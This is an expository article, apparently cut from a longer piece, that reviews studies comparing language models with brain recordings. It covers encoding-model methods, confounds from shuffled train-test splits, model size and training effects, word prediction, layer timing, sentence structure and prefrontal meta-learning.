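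Dehaene and Naccache see a more basic difference in that the brain stays active without input, while a transformer responds only when it has something to process. The transformer's sequence of layers, and the text it writes and then reads back, may partly make up for the missing loops. Claude also has no body, and its weights don't change to store lasting memories of a conversation. The J-space shares its units with all the model's other activity, whereas the theory predicts specialised neurons in the brain, so any resemblance is in function rather than circuitry.

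Outsiders can't repeat the main experiments on Claude because Anthropic doesn't publish its weights, but they can apply the lens to open models, as Hugging Face's *J-Space* does with a small example. Dehaene and Naccache write that swapping one conscious thought for another in people "remains a dream for neuroscientists".

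## Predicting brain activity from language models, and the confounds in the scores

Researchers can rarely replace one thought with another in a living person, so they mostly compare models with brains by recording activity in both. Many studies report that a model's activity predicts brain activity well above chance. But some of that success came from simple features of the experiments, such as a sentence's position in its passage.

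### From text to a brain score

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow changes in neural activity by several seconds. It covers the whole brain in small cubes called voxels, but one scan often takes about two seconds, long enough for a listener to hear several words. Electrocorticography records electrical activity from electrodes that surgeons place on the surface of the brain, usually in patients with epilepsy. It can follow the response to each word, but only where a patient has electrodes.

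To link either kind of recording to a language model, researchers fit an encoding model, a regression that predicts brain activity from the language model's internal activity on the same text. For each word or sentence $t$, they take a vector $x_t$ from one layer of the language model and the response $y_t$ of one voxel or electrode. Ridge regression then finds the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\sum_t (y_t-w\cdot x_t)^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

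The second term, the penalty on large weights, matters because the vectors are long and brain data are scarce. GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, has vectors of 1,600 numbers, while one widely used fMRI experiment has 384 sentences. With more weights than sentences, a regression without a penalty can fit its training data perfectly and still fail to predict responses to new sentences.

Researchers therefore fit the regression on part of the recordings and test it on the rest. The usual score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses in the test data, averaged over voxels or electrodes.

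Raw scores are low. *Aligning brains into a shared space improves their alignment* (2025) reports an average correlation of 0.188 for electrode recordings from eight people who heard the same 30-minute podcast. The average rose to 0.257 when the researchers estimated what the listeners' responses had in common and used this to remove noise from each person's data. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation explained, roughly 4% and 7%.

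No model could predict brain recordings perfectly, because they contain a lot of noise. Researchers therefore often divide a model's raw correlation with the recordings by a noise ceiling, an estimate of the highest correlation any model could reach. *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) mostly estimated this ceiling by predicting one person's responses from other people's and extrapolating to an unlimited number of people. The ceiling for the experiment with 384 sentences was 0.086, so a raw correlation of 0.08 would become a normalised score of 0.93.

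A normalised score is only as reliable as its ceiling. For a companion experiment with 243 sentences, AlKhamissi and colleagues report a ceiling of 0.144, whereas *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2025) uses 0.32. A raw correlation of 0.13 would give a score of 0.90 with the first ceiling and 0.41 with the second. The two studies selected different voxels, so both ceilings may be reasonable, but readers can't compare the scores directly. Some of AlKhamissi and colleagues' normalised scores are above 1, which would be impossible if the ceiling were a true maximum.

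### Three claims from 2021

The most cited study of this kind is *The neural architecture of language* by Martin Schrimpf and others (2021), who compared 43 models on three sets of recordings. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, summarise its main results before challenging them:

1. GPT-2 XL predicted brain activity best. In one dataset it explained 100% of the variance that the noise ceiling allowed.
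2. Models that were better at predicting the next word were also better at predicting brain activity.
3. Transformers with random weights, which had not trained on any text, did surprisingly well.

Schrimpf and others took the first two results as evidence that prediction shapes how people understand language. They thought the third might mean that the transformer design itself favours brain-like computation. These claims bear on whether models and brains share mechanisms, because they attribute the resemblance to particular properties of the models and not just to the shared text.

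The recordings came from three earlier experiments:

| Data | Recording | People | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | fMRI | 10 | 627 sentences in short passages, read one sentence at a time |
| Sentences | Electrodes | 5 | 52 unconnected sentences of eight words, read one word at a time |
| Stories | fMRI | 5 | 8 stories, heard over 1,317 scans |

### How neighbouring sentences give away the answer

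Schrimpf and others used shuffled splits, which assign individual sentences to the training or test data regardless of which passage they belong to. Suppose someone reads a passage about bees and then one about glaciers, and one voxel responds like this:

| Sentence | Response |
|---|---|
| Bees live in hives. | 1.1 |
| Each hive has a queen. | 1.3 |
| Workers collect nectar. | 1.2 |
| They turn it into honey. | 1.0 |
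| Glaciers form from snow. | −0.9 |
| The snow turns to ice. | −1.1 |
| The ice flows downhill. | −1.2 |
| It melts near the sea. | −1.0 |

Responses within each passage are similar, perhaps only because the reader was more alert at the start. A shuffled split might put "Workers collect nectar" in the test data and the other three bee sentences in the training data. Their average response is 1.13, close to the measured 1.2. A model can make this prediction without any information about bees or nectar, as long as it gives similar vectors to sentences that appeared close together.

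A contiguous split holds out the whole bee passage, so the neighbours of a test sentence are also in the test data. A model can then succeed only if it captures something the passage shares with other passages.

Hadidi and colleagues built a baseline that encodes only how close sentences are in time. They gave each sentence its own coordinate, then blurred it across neighbouring sentences in the same passage. The second bee sentence might have the vector (0.2, 0.6, 0.2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), while the glacier sentences have non-zero values only in the last four places. With shuffled splits, this baseline predicted brain activity about as well as GPT-2 XL, or better, in all three datasets. It accounted for over 80% of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained in the passage data, over 50% in the sentence data and nearly 100% in the story data.

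With contiguous splits, the baseline scores zero by design. GPT-2 XL's scores fell but remained significantly above zero. In a separate analysis of the passage data, AlKhamissi and colleagues found that holding out whole topics halved the raw scores of trained models.

Sentences in the same passage usually share a topic, so some of what the baseline captured with shuffled splits was probably a response to the language. Shuffled splits can't separate this response from slow changes in the signal. Subtracting a fixed amount from the scores wouldn't correct the error, because it affects some models and layers more than others. In the passage data, GPT-2 XL's early and late layers did best with shuffled splits, but its middle layers did best with contiguous ones.

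The problem extends to some later work. Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language*, reported that models predict brain activity well even after training on about as much text as a child might encounter. Hadidi and colleagues reply that, with shuffled splits, a baseline never trained on text does as well as GPT-2 XL, so a high score is weak evidence of whether a model learns from a realistic amount of language.

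### What survives with contiguous splits

When Hadidi and colleagues repeated the comparison with contiguous splits, models like GPT-2, which process text from left to right, no longer consistently scored highest. Bidirectional transformers, which also use later words, and recurrent networks did about as well.

Part of GPT-2's apparent advantage in the passage data came from how researchers turned token vectors into a single sentence vector. Schrimpf and others used the vector of the last token, which was always a full stop. With this method, left-to-right transformers significantly outperformed bidirectional ones in 51.1% of pairwise comparisons, even with contiguous splits. When the vectors of all the tokens were averaged or summed instead, the figure was below 10%.

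The link with next-word prediction also disappeared. Among 34 models whose word vectors depend on context, those that predicted the next word better did not predict brain activity significantly better in any of the three datasets. A correlation appeared only when the analysis included two older models with static word vectors, which give "bank" the same vector whether the text is about rivers or money. These two models are worse at predicting both words and brain activity, so including them can create a trend that isn't present among the others.

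Hadidi and colleagues then asked how much of the remaining success had a simple explanation. For the passage data, they recorded only whether a sentence came first, second, third or fourth, and how many words it contained. They combined these with GloVe, a standard set of static word vectors. To measure the overlap with a language model, they calculated

$$\Omega=\left(1-\frac{R^2_{\text{both}}-R^2_{\text{simple}}}{R^2_{\text{LLM}}}\right)\times 100\%$$

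where $R^2$ is the share of variance explained in the test data by the language model, by the simple features, or by both together. Suppose GPT-2 XL explains 5%, the simple features 4.5% and the combination 5.2%. GPT-2 XL then adds 0.7 percentage points to the simple features, which is 14% of what it explains alone, so the simple features account for the other 86%.

| | Passages | Sentences | Stories |
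|---|---|---|---|
| Simple features | Position, word rate, GloVe | Position | Position, word rate |
| Share of trained GPT-2 XL's explained variance | Over 85% | Over 80% | Nearly 100% |
| Where adding GPT-2 XL significantly helped | 3.4% of voxels | 4.7% of electrodes | None of 60 regions |

GloVe is missing from the last two columns because it didn't improve on the other features there. Three other language models gave similar results. For untrained GPT-2 XL, position and word rate alone accounted for over 98% of the explained variance in every dataset.

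This last result removes most of the reason to think that the transformer design is itself brain-like. GPT-2 adds a vector for position to the vector for each token, so its activity reflects word order even when its weights are random. AlKhamissi and colleagues view untrained models more favourably, but their findings are compatible with this. Among small untrained networks, transformers that add position in this way predicted brain activity better than those that encode it by another method. Averaging the vectors of all the tokens also worked better than processing the last token alone.

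Parra found that removing position information from language models lowered their brain scores (correlations divided by the noise ceiling) by up to 0.4, and treats this as evidence that sentence structure matters to the match between models and brains. A confound with position would cause the same drop. It is harder for such a confound to explain his other main finding, that three transformers trained on protein sequences instead of language did not predict brain activity, since models of such similar design presumably encode position too.

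Position may also be more than a confound. In the sentence data, activity at many electrodes rises from word to word, which the researchers who collected the data linked to building up the sentence's meaning. A language model might capture that process, but a simple count of words would still predict much of the same rise. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a response to position from a response to content that changes with position. Their results show that these datasets can't reveal which features of language drive the match, but leave open whether the models and the brain have more in common than position and word rate.

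### Do the old results hold in larger datasets?

The neuroscientist Samuel Nastase reviewed an earlier version of the critique in *Open reviews* (2025). He thought it was "unequivocally correct" about the methodological errors but worried that readers would apply it to the whole field. By his count, most published studies use contiguous splits. In the final paper, Hadidi and colleagues similarly found that only one of the 28 studies they examined on other datasets had used shuffled splits.

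Nastase also called the three datasets "weird". They cover ten, five and five people, and two of them consist of short, artificial texts that may not engage readers much. Language models may have little advantage over simple features when the text provides little context. Another concern is that the studies kept only voxels that responded more strongly to sentences than to strings of nonsense words. A voxel can pass this test by responding strongly to every sentence, but an encoding model needs responses that differ between sentences.

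Larger studies with valid train-test splits have found the link between how well a model predicts the next word and how well it predicts brain activity. Nastase cites one that scanned 100 people with fMRI and recorded 95 with magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head, and another in which each person listened to five hours of stories. Nastase has co-authored several studies in this field, so he has a stake in the dispute, but this objection relies on published results that others can check.

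In the published paper, Hadidi and colleagues limit their conclusions to the three datasets and describe the evidence elsewhere as mixed but "leaning positive". They list several limits of their analysis. For example, with so little data, noise can make a regression on 1,600 features perform worse than one on five, which puts large models at a disadvantage. The percentages for the story data are also unstable because GPT-2 XL explained almost no variance there.

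The original evidence for the second claim has therefore failed, but better data support the claim. That support is a correlation across models. Whether the brain itself predicts upcoming words is a separate question, which researchers study by looking at brain signals before a word is heard.

### Larger models

Larger language models predict text more accurately, so they should also predict brain activity better if the two abilities go together. In *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023) found that encoding performance in three people rose by about 15% with model size.

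*Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the trend with electrodes. Ten patients listened to a 30-minute podcast, and the researchers analysed 160 electrodes in eight of them. They divided the podcast into ten contiguous segments, trained each encoding model on nine and tested it on the tenth. Across language models with 82 million to 70 billion weights, the correlation between predicted and recorded brain activity rose roughly in line with the logarithm of model size, then levelled off at around 7 billion weights. Within one family of models trained on the same text, the largest predicted activity better than the smallest at about a third of the electrodes.

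The smallest model in that family also did significantly better after training than with random weights, and it clearly outperformed both GloVe and basic speech features. Training on language therefore contributed something that a simple vocabulary lookup did not. A peer reviewer, whose comments appear in *Scale matters*, an earlier version of the paper, questioned the choice of electrodes, because Hong and colleagues had kept those whose activity GloVe could predict. This choice limits the findings to those sites, but it should favour GloVe, so it can't easily explain why the language models did better than GloVe.

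Reading gives a similar result. Readers' eyes often jump back to an earlier word. In *Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing*, Gao, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's attention to earlier words predicted these jumps and the accompanying brain activity, using fMRI and eye-tracking data from 50 people who read five science articles. Both predictions improved with model size, up to LLaMA with 65 billion weights.

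The design has two weaknesses. The regression for eye movements had one predictor for each attention head, so larger models, which have more heads (64 in the largest LLaMA and 32 in the smallest), had more predictors. The test data were only the last 15 of 148 sentences, about half an article, so the training data presumably included the start of the same article. In *Larger language models better align with the reading brain*, Nastase (2025) responds to the worry about overfitting by saying that the test sentences were new and that the effect of size remains when researchers reduce all models to the same number of dimensions. For the second point he cites other studies, by Antonello and colleagues and by Hong and colleagues, so the control supports the general trend more than this particular result.

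Instruction tuning, which trains a model further to follow users' requests, made no difference to the match in Gao and colleagues' data. It also made next-word prediction slightly worse, with an average loss on the test articles of 4.88 for the 7-billion-weight LLaMA and 5.38 for Alpaca, its instruction-tuned version. The result for the match conflicts with *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (Aw, Montariol and colleagues, 2023). Aw and colleagues used shuffled splits, and Hadidi and colleagues recommend repeating the test with contiguous ones. Aw and colleagues also compared brain activity with the models' internal representations, whereas Gao and colleagues used attention weights.

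AlKhamissi and colleagues reached a different conclusion about model size. They compared eight Pythia models, with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, using the same number of units from each. They chose the units that responded most selectively to sentences, much as neuroscientists choose voxels. On this measure, the average match to brain activity declined from 1 billion weights upwards.

Hong and colleagues had also made the models' vectors equally long, but by compressing the whole layer, and the advantage of larger models remained. Selecting units instead discards the information in the rest. If a large model spreads the same information over more units, a fixed number of units will contain less of it. This could explain part of the disagreement, though the two studies also used different recordings and models.

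### Longer training

AlKhamissi and colleagues also tested the Pythia models at 34 points during training, over about 300 billion tokens. They used five sets of brain recordings and held out whole stories or topics. The match with the brain's language regions hardly changed during the first 128 million tokens, rose sharply until about 8 billion, and then levelled off. A different model, SmolLM2, showed no clear gain between 250 billion and 4 trillion tokens, and its average normalised scores were between 0.47 and 0.54.

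In the passage data, the match with an early visual area stayed about the same throughout training, so the rise did not occur in every part of the brain.

The match with brain activity followed the models' knowledge of grammar more closely than their world knowledge and reasoning. Grammar also developed early, while world knowledge and reasoning kept improving. AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that the language regions mainly encode the formal structure of language. This fits evidence that people with damage confined to these regions can lose language and still do mathematics. But any two measures that rise early and then level off will appear to move together, so the similar curves only weakly support a specific link with grammar.

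Early in training, models that predicted words better also matched brain activity better and better explained how long 180 people spent reading each word. These relationships faded after about 2 billion tokens. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that models diverge from human language processing once they predict text better than people can, because they start to use statistical patterns that people don't. They cite an earlier study for the claim that models surpass people, but did not measure human performance at the 2-billion-token point.

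The correlation could have faded partly because the scores levelled off. When a score has almost stopped changing, most of its variation from one point in training to the next is noise, which won't correlate with anything. In the larger models, however, the match with the brain and the match with reading times became negatively correlated late in training, which random noise around a plateau wouldn't normally cause.

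## Three more specific brain claims: word prediction, order of processing and sentence structure

A high brain score doesn't show what a language model and a brain have in common. Researchers have therefore also tested whether the brain predicts upcoming words, whether it processes each word in the same order as a model's layers do, and whether it represents sentence structure as a model does.

### Brain activity before a word begins

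In 2022, Ariel Goldstein and others reported what looked like direct evidence that the brain predicts upcoming words. They recorded from electrodes in patients who listened to a 30-minute podcast, then fitted encoding models that used each word's vector to predict brain activity before and after the word began. These models predicted activity better than chance as early as two seconds before the listener heard the word, and this early match was stronger for words that were easy to predict from context. The researchers took both findings as signs that the brain activates its representation of a likely word in advance.

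*Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* (Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler explanation. Neighbouring words carry information about each other, so a word's vector also carries information about what the listener heard just before it. Antonello's commentary on the paper, *Language Models* (2026), gives "Statue of Liberty" as an example.

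Suppose a podcast mentions the Statue of Liberty several times. Each time, the brain responds to "Statue of" just before the listener hears "Liberty". A regression given the vector for "Liberty" can learn to predict that earlier response, because the same response came before "Liberty" on other occasions. It can do this even if the brain did not anticipate the word.

In the simplest case, with one feature $x$ per word and a brain response $y$ that depends only on the current word, the correlations multiply:

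$$\rho(x_t,\,y_{t-1})=\rho(x_t,\,x_{t-1})\times\rho(x_{t-1},\,y_{t-1})$$

If the feature's values for neighbouring words correlate at 0.5, and its value for each word correlates at 0.2 with the response to that word, then its value will correlate at 0.1 with the response to the previous word.

Bayes' rule suggests why the early match is stronger for predictable words:

$$\frac{P(\text{next}\mid\text{previous})}{P(\text{next})}=\frac{P(\text{previous}\mid\text{next})}{P(\text{previous})}$$

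Suppose "liberty" is one word in 100,000 overall but is the next word half the time after "statue of". Seeing "statue of" makes "liberty" 50,000 times more likely than usual to come next, so seeing "liberty" must also make it 50,000 times more likely than usual that the preceding words were "statue of". Words that are easy to predict from their context therefore tend to be good clues to that context.

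### The same effects without a brain

To test this explanation, Schönmann and colleagues looked for the same effects in systems that can't predict anything. Both of Goldstein's findings appeared again in magnetic-field recordings (magnetoencephalography) of three people who each listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories. Word vectors predicted early activity 17% to 46% better for predictable words, depending on the person, although the differences in correlation were only 0.004 to 0.011.

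The researchers then replaced the brain activity with the vectors of the words the person was hearing at each moment. In another version, they replaced it with basic measurements of the sound, such as its loudness in eight frequency bands. Both effects appeared in the sound measurements, even though a sound recording makes no predictions about the next word.

| What the next word's vector had to predict | Better than chance before the word? | Better for predictable words? |
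|---|---|---|
| Brain activity, natural speech | Yes | Yes |
| Vectors of earlier words | Yes | Yes |
| Sound of natural speech | Yes | Yes |
| Brain activity, computer-generated speech | Yes | Not reliably |
| Sound of computer-generated speech | Yes | No |

The rows for computer-generated speech come from a second set of recordings, with 27 people. When the effect of predictability was missing from the sound, it was also unreliable in the brain. This suggests the brain results follow the properties of the speech, although the second dataset also had less than a tenth as much data per person.

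Goldstein and others had anticipated the problem and tried to remove it. In one control, they gave each word an arbitrary vector that encodes nothing but the word's identity, and kept only the first occurrence of each pair of neighbouring words, so "Sherlock Holmes" would count once. Schönmann and colleagues found that arbitrary vectors still predicted the earlier sound after this step. Language has other regularities besides exact pairs. A noun such as "hat" may follow "a", "the" or "his", all short words, so a regression can learn roughly what comes before "hat" without seeing any pair twice.

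A stricter control removes from each vector everything that the previous word's vector can predict. After this, later vectors no longer predicted earlier vectors, but they still predicted earlier sounds. This is because what remains of the vector for "Holmes" still distinguishes it from other words, so the regression can still learn which sounds tend to come before it. The same effects appeared in the podcast from the 2022 study, and neither control removed them.

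This result undermines the method but doesn't rule out prediction in the brain. Schönmann and colleagues suggest that an early match larger than the speech itself can explain would be evidence for prediction. They didn't find one, but the test is hard to pass with their data because brain recordings contain much more noise than a measurement of sound. Electrodes on the brain might give a clearer answer.

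### What evidence for prediction remains

Much of the other evidence comes from what happens after a word begins. People read predictable words faster, and their brains respond differently to them. Bernstein Network's *Language processing* (2026) describes a recent study in which the brain's response to a word was weaker the higher the probability a language model gave it. That fits with the brain predicting words in advance, but a predictable word may also be easier to combine with the rest of the sentence once the listener has heard it. Psycholinguists have debated these two explanations for years.

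The study also found that activity rose before a word began. A general rise doesn't show which word the brain expected, if any, and in continuous speech the previous word is usually still being spoken at that moment. A news article by El Ezzi goes much further and calls the study a strong indication that brains and models obey identical mathematical laws of information processing. A relationship between a word's probability and the size of the brain's response can't support that claim.

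Desbordes, Piron and colleagues (2026) note in *Are predictable words processed earlier?* that there is also little direct evidence that predictability affects the timing or speed of processing. There is therefore strong evidence that predictability matters, but much weaker evidence that the brain activates specific words in advance during ordinary listening.

Even if the brain predicts words, prediction may not be why language models match it. Antonello and Alexander Huth had earlier proposed that next-word training leads a model to discover features of language that are useful for many tasks. Knowing whether a noun is plural, for example, helps to predict the next verb, but also to translate the sentence or work out how many people it is about. A brain that used such features only to understand speech would still resemble a model that learned them through prediction.

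This account can explain why, in large datasets, models that predict words better also tend to match brains better. The better predictors would also have more useful features, and those features would produce the match. To separate the two explanations, researchers need models that learn similar features from a different kind of training, or models that predict equally well with different features.

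### Deeper layers and later responses

In a second study, published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, Goldstein and others examined the order in which the brain processes a word. They used electrode recordings from nine patients listening to a 30-minute podcast. For each layer of GPT-2, they fitted encoding models at many moments around the start of each word and noted when the layer predicted brain activity best. Deeper layers predicted it best at later moments. In the inferior frontal gyrus, a language region that includes Broca's area, the correlation between a layer's depth and the time of its best match was 0.85.

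SciTechDaily's *Scientists Are Surprised by How Closely the Brain Resembles AI* (2026) reports that the researchers also used Llama 2, and that the models' vectors explained the brain activity better than phonemes (the speech sounds that distinguish words) or morphemes (the smallest meaningful parts of words) did. This comparison mainly shows that context matters, because a list of phonemes or morphemes leaves out the rules that combine them. The article, however, presents the result as a challenge to theories based on symbols and rules.

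The figure of 0.85 measures how consistent the order is, not how long the delays are. The correlation would be perfect whether three successive layers matched best at 300, 301 and 302 milliseconds or at 300, 400 and 500.

Almost any gradual build-up of context might produce this order. In GPT-2, a vector starts as a representation of the word itself and picks up information from the preceding text layer by layer. A listener also has to identify a word before relating it to the rest of the story. Early layers should therefore match early brain responses, and deep layers later ones, even if the brain's method of combining words is quite unlike attention. The order is evidence that the brain doesn't handle a word and its context all at once, but it doesn't show which operations the brain uses to combine them.

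The next word could also contribute to this order. Training pushes GPT-2's deepest layers to represent the next word. The podcast from the 2022 study had 5,136 words in 30 minutes, or one every 0.35 seconds on average, so half a second after a word begins, a listener is often hearing the next one. A deep layer could match later brain activity partly because it contains information about that next word. Schönmann and colleagues identified the same problem in the period before a word begins, and their use of the sound as a control would help here too. If deeper layers also match later sounds, the order may come partly from the speech.

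### The same story in three languages

If model depth corresponds to a hierarchy in the brain, early layers should also best match regions that process sound, and deep layers should best match regions that process meaning. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) looked for this pattern in fMRI recordings of 49 English, 35 Mandarin and 28 French speakers. Each group heard *The Little Prince* in its own language, in nine parts of about ten minutes each. The researchers held out one whole part at a time for testing, which avoids the leakage between training and test data that shuffled splits cause.

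Multilingual BERT, a transformer that uses both earlier and later words, predicted activity in much the same regions in all three languages. These regions included the usual language regions, regions involved in following a story, and structures deep in the brain. The correlations were small, and the highest average for any large brain network was 0.038.

There was no clear progression through the layers. Most pairs of layers didn't differ significantly in most of the 416 regions, although the vectors changed steadily with depth. The regions where early layers did best were in the temporal lobe for Mandarin, the frontal lobe for English and the visual part of the brain for French. GPT-2 gave a similar result. Mistral, a larger model, showed bigger differences between layers in some regions, but again no orderly progression from sensory regions to higher ones.

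These findings contradict the electrode study less directly than they seem to. Yang and colleagues' evidence is against a simple map from layers to places in the brain, whereas Goldstein's claim is about timing. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that fMRI data with one scan every two seconds can't show whether one layer matches brain activity a few hundred milliseconds later than another.

Yang and colleagues also tested what context adds. FastText, a set of static word vectors, predicted brain activity at least as well as multilingual BERT. But when they compared the English model's last layer with its input layer, the last layer contributed extra information in 46 regions and the input layer in none. Context evidently adds something, but not enough to beat good static vectors overall. The comparison may underestimate context's contribution, because the model received only the current sentence,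 about 15 words on average, and none of the story before it.

To test the role of prediction, they measured each layer's surprisal, which is minus the log-probability it assigns to the actual word. Surprisal fell through the layers and dropped sharply at the last one, but brain scores followed a different curve, so the layers that identified words best were not the ones that matched the brain best. This fits Antonello and Huth's account. But unlike a listener, the model could also use words that came later in the sentence, so its surprisal doesn't measure how well someone could predict the next word.

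Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025) used the same recordings for a harder test of generalisation in *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*. They trained an encoding model on an English speaker's brain activity and the vectors from an English-only model, and compared its predictions with the activity of French and Mandarin speakers for the corresponding sentences. The predictions carried over between all the languages in nearly the same regions as within a language, though they were slightly weaker in areas that process speech sounds.

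So the match can't depend entirely on the sounds or vocabulary of one language. Shared meaning is the most natural explanation, but translation also preserves other things. A long sentence usually stays long, for example, and brain activity can depend on sentence length. The listeners were also following the same plot. The result therefore shows that models and brains respond to something preserved in translation, but not that they extract it in the same way.

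### Who did what to whom

"The director brought the cameraman to the equipment" contains the same words as "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director" but describes a different event. Ordinary stories contain few such pairs, so a model can predict brain activity quite well from the words alone. Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025), in *When word order matters*, wrote sentences that separate the two kinds of information. (This is James Fodor, not the Jerry Fodor who argued that neural networks can't combine known parts systematically.)

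The researchers made 108 sentences in six groups of 18. Each group started from one sentence, which they changed by replacing words, adding details such as a time or place, or swapping the roles of the people and objects. Thirty people read every sentence four times in a high-resolution fMRI scanner, with occasional questions to check that they were paying attention.

The researchers then used representational similarity analysis. For every pair of sentences, they measured how similar the two patterns of brain activity were, and how similar the sentences were according to a model. They calculated the match as the correlation between these two sets of similarities. Unlike an encoding model, this method doesn't fit a separate weight to each number in a model's vectors.

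Of the 5,778 possible pairs, 918 paired sentences from the same group, which share many words. The table gives the results for these pairs, after allowing for sentence length. The last column uses similarity ratings from 502 online participants.

| Model | How it represents a sentence | Match with the brain's language regions | Match with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | The words, without their order | −0.204 | 0.437 |
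| Five transformers, average result | One vector for the whole sentence | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Graph | A diagram of an event and its participants | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Hybrid | Separate word vectors for each role, such as who acted | 0.070 | 0.698 |

The averaged word vectors for the two sentences about the cameraman are identical, so this model gives them the highest possible similarity. It gives a lower similarity to a pair of sentences that describe the same event when one adds a few details. The brain tended to show the opposite pattern, which explains the negative correlation. Transformers did better than averaging but still gave sentences with swapped roles too high a similarity. These models ranked much the same in the language regions and across the cortex outside the visual areas.

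Fodor and colleagues had publicly registered their prediction that the hybrid would do best, followed by the transformers and then the averaged vectors. This makes it less likely that they chose a favourable comparison afterwards. But even the hybrid matched brain activity only weakly. Across all 5,778 pairs, where most sentences contained different words, every model correlated positively with brain activity, and the averaged vectors did about as well as the transformers.

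### What the reviewers questioned

The oddest result is that people's ratings hardly matched the brain data for sentences in the same group. If the scans measured what readers took the sentences to mean, the ratings should have been among the best predictors. The researchers point out that different people did the two tasks, and that raters compared sentences side by side while readers in the scanner saw them one at a time. These differences may explain part of the mismatch, but some doubt remains about which aspect of the sentences the brain similarities reflect.

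The graph model's strongest match was in the visual cortex, which suggests that the appearance of the sentences played some part. Fodor and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis, controlling for activity there. The models ranked in the same order, although a reviewer noted that the main correlations became weaker.

The models also use different measures of similarity. Comparing the same graphs in a second way changed the sign of their correlation with brain activity. Each result therefore applies to a model together with its measure, and can't show that graphs in general are more brain-like than vectors.

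A reviewer of the first version of *When word order matters* pointed out that the sentences differed in more than structure. Pairs such as "the boy kicked the ball" and "the ball kicked the boy" would isolate structure better. The reviewer also argued that a low correlation doesn't mean transformers lack information about sentence structure.

The researchers agree with this last point, and their results support it. When they asked GPT-4 to rate the similarity of sentences in the same group, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.838, a higher correlation than any model in the table achieved. They also used GPT-4 to label the roles for the hybrid. A transformer can clearly work out who did what to whom, even if that information has little effect on how similar its sentence vectors are overall. An encoding model could give more weight to the parts of a vector that carry roles, so a transformer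 that fails this test might still predict the same brain activity well.

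## Brain circuits proposed to do what attention and meta-learning do

Neuroscientists and AI researchers have named particular brain regions and cells that might do what attention or meta-learning does. These are claims about circuits, the most demanding of the four grades of resemblance. They are easier to test than claims of a general likeness, because experimenters can disable the named part and check whether the predicted ability disappears.

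### Dopamine and the prefrontal cortex

Some brain cells release more dopamine when a reward is better than expected. In the standard theory, this signal changes the neural connections that produced the animal's recent actions, so that the animal repeats the actions that were rewarded. But neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, also track recent choices, recent rewards and the value of each option. These neurons seem to form a second, complete system for learning from reward.

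Wang and Kurth-Nelson (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, proposed that the dopamine system trains a second learning system in the prefrontal cortex. In their account, dopamine drives an outer loop that slowly adjusts the connections within the prefrontal cortex and the deeper regions it works with over many related tasks. Eventually the activity circulating there forms an inner loop that can learn a new task by itself.

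They demonstrated the idea on a two-armed bandit, a choice between two levers that pay out with unknown probabilities. A recurrent network played a long series of bandits, each with new probabilities, while reinforcement learning adjusted its weights. At every step the network received its last action and the resulting reward as input. The researchers then froze the weights and gave the network new bandits. It tried both levers and gradually settled on the better one, about as efficiently as standard algorithms for the problem. Because its weights could no longer change, the network must have learned through changes in its activity.

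The inner loop also adapts to the kind of task used in training. In one version, the two levers' reward probabilities always added up to 1. Suppose one lever gives a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%, but the player doesn't know which is which. A single failure on the left lever makes it 75% likely that the right one is better, even though the player has never tried it. A network trained on levers linked in this way found the better one faster than a network trained on unrelated levers.

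The same design reproduced several findings from people and monkeys. For example, people learn faster from each outcome when payoffs keep changing than when they are stable, and the network did too with its weights frozen. About 37% of its units tracked how changeable the payoffs were. But Wang and Kurth-Nelson simulated results that other researchers had already published, and they looked for broad patterns rather than a close fit to the data. The theory concerns recurrent networks, so evidence for it supports meta-learning in the brain but not anything like attention.

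### Tests in mice and rats

*Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues, 2023) tested the two loops separately in mice. The mice licked left or right for water, and the better side changed every 60 to 80 trials. Over weeks of training, they learned to follow recent rewards. The researchers used light to block a protein that neurons need to strengthen their connections, but only in the orbitofrontal cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex.

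| What the researchers did | When | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked the strengthening of connections | During 30 training sessions | Mice learned the task more slowly |
| Blocked the strengthening of connections | After training | No detectable change |
| Silenced the region's activity before some choices | After training | Past rewards largely stopped influencing those choices |

This fits the theory's prediction that changes in connections matter for acquiring the strategy and activity matters for using it. The result is much stronger evidence than a simulation, although the groups were small (five mice in each group of the first experiment) and the drug-like block left other, short-lived forms of synaptic change intact. The mice also practised only one task, so the experiment shows that slow learning produced a fast way of tracking rewards, but not that the mice would have learned a different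 task more quickly. It also did not test whether dopamine drives the slow changes.

Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, examined how the fast procedure itself changes. Four rats searched for food in a maze with three patches. The longer a rat stayed in one patch, the less likely it was to find food there, and the patch recovered once the rat left for another. At first the rats stayed until the food ran out. Within a week they left good patches early, sometimes straight after a reward.

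Sun and colleagues recorded 70 to 500 neurons at a time in another prefrontal region and estimated from their activity how strongly each rat was inclined to leave. Early in training, a reward lowered this estimate. Once the rats had learned the rule, the estimate rose even after a reward, consistent with them expecting the patch to run out. In three of the four rats, the estimate also came to reset more strongly when the rat returned to a recovered patch, before the rat knew whether there was food. The researchers did not measure or block synaptic changes, so the cause of the shift is unclear.

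### Attention as recall from memory

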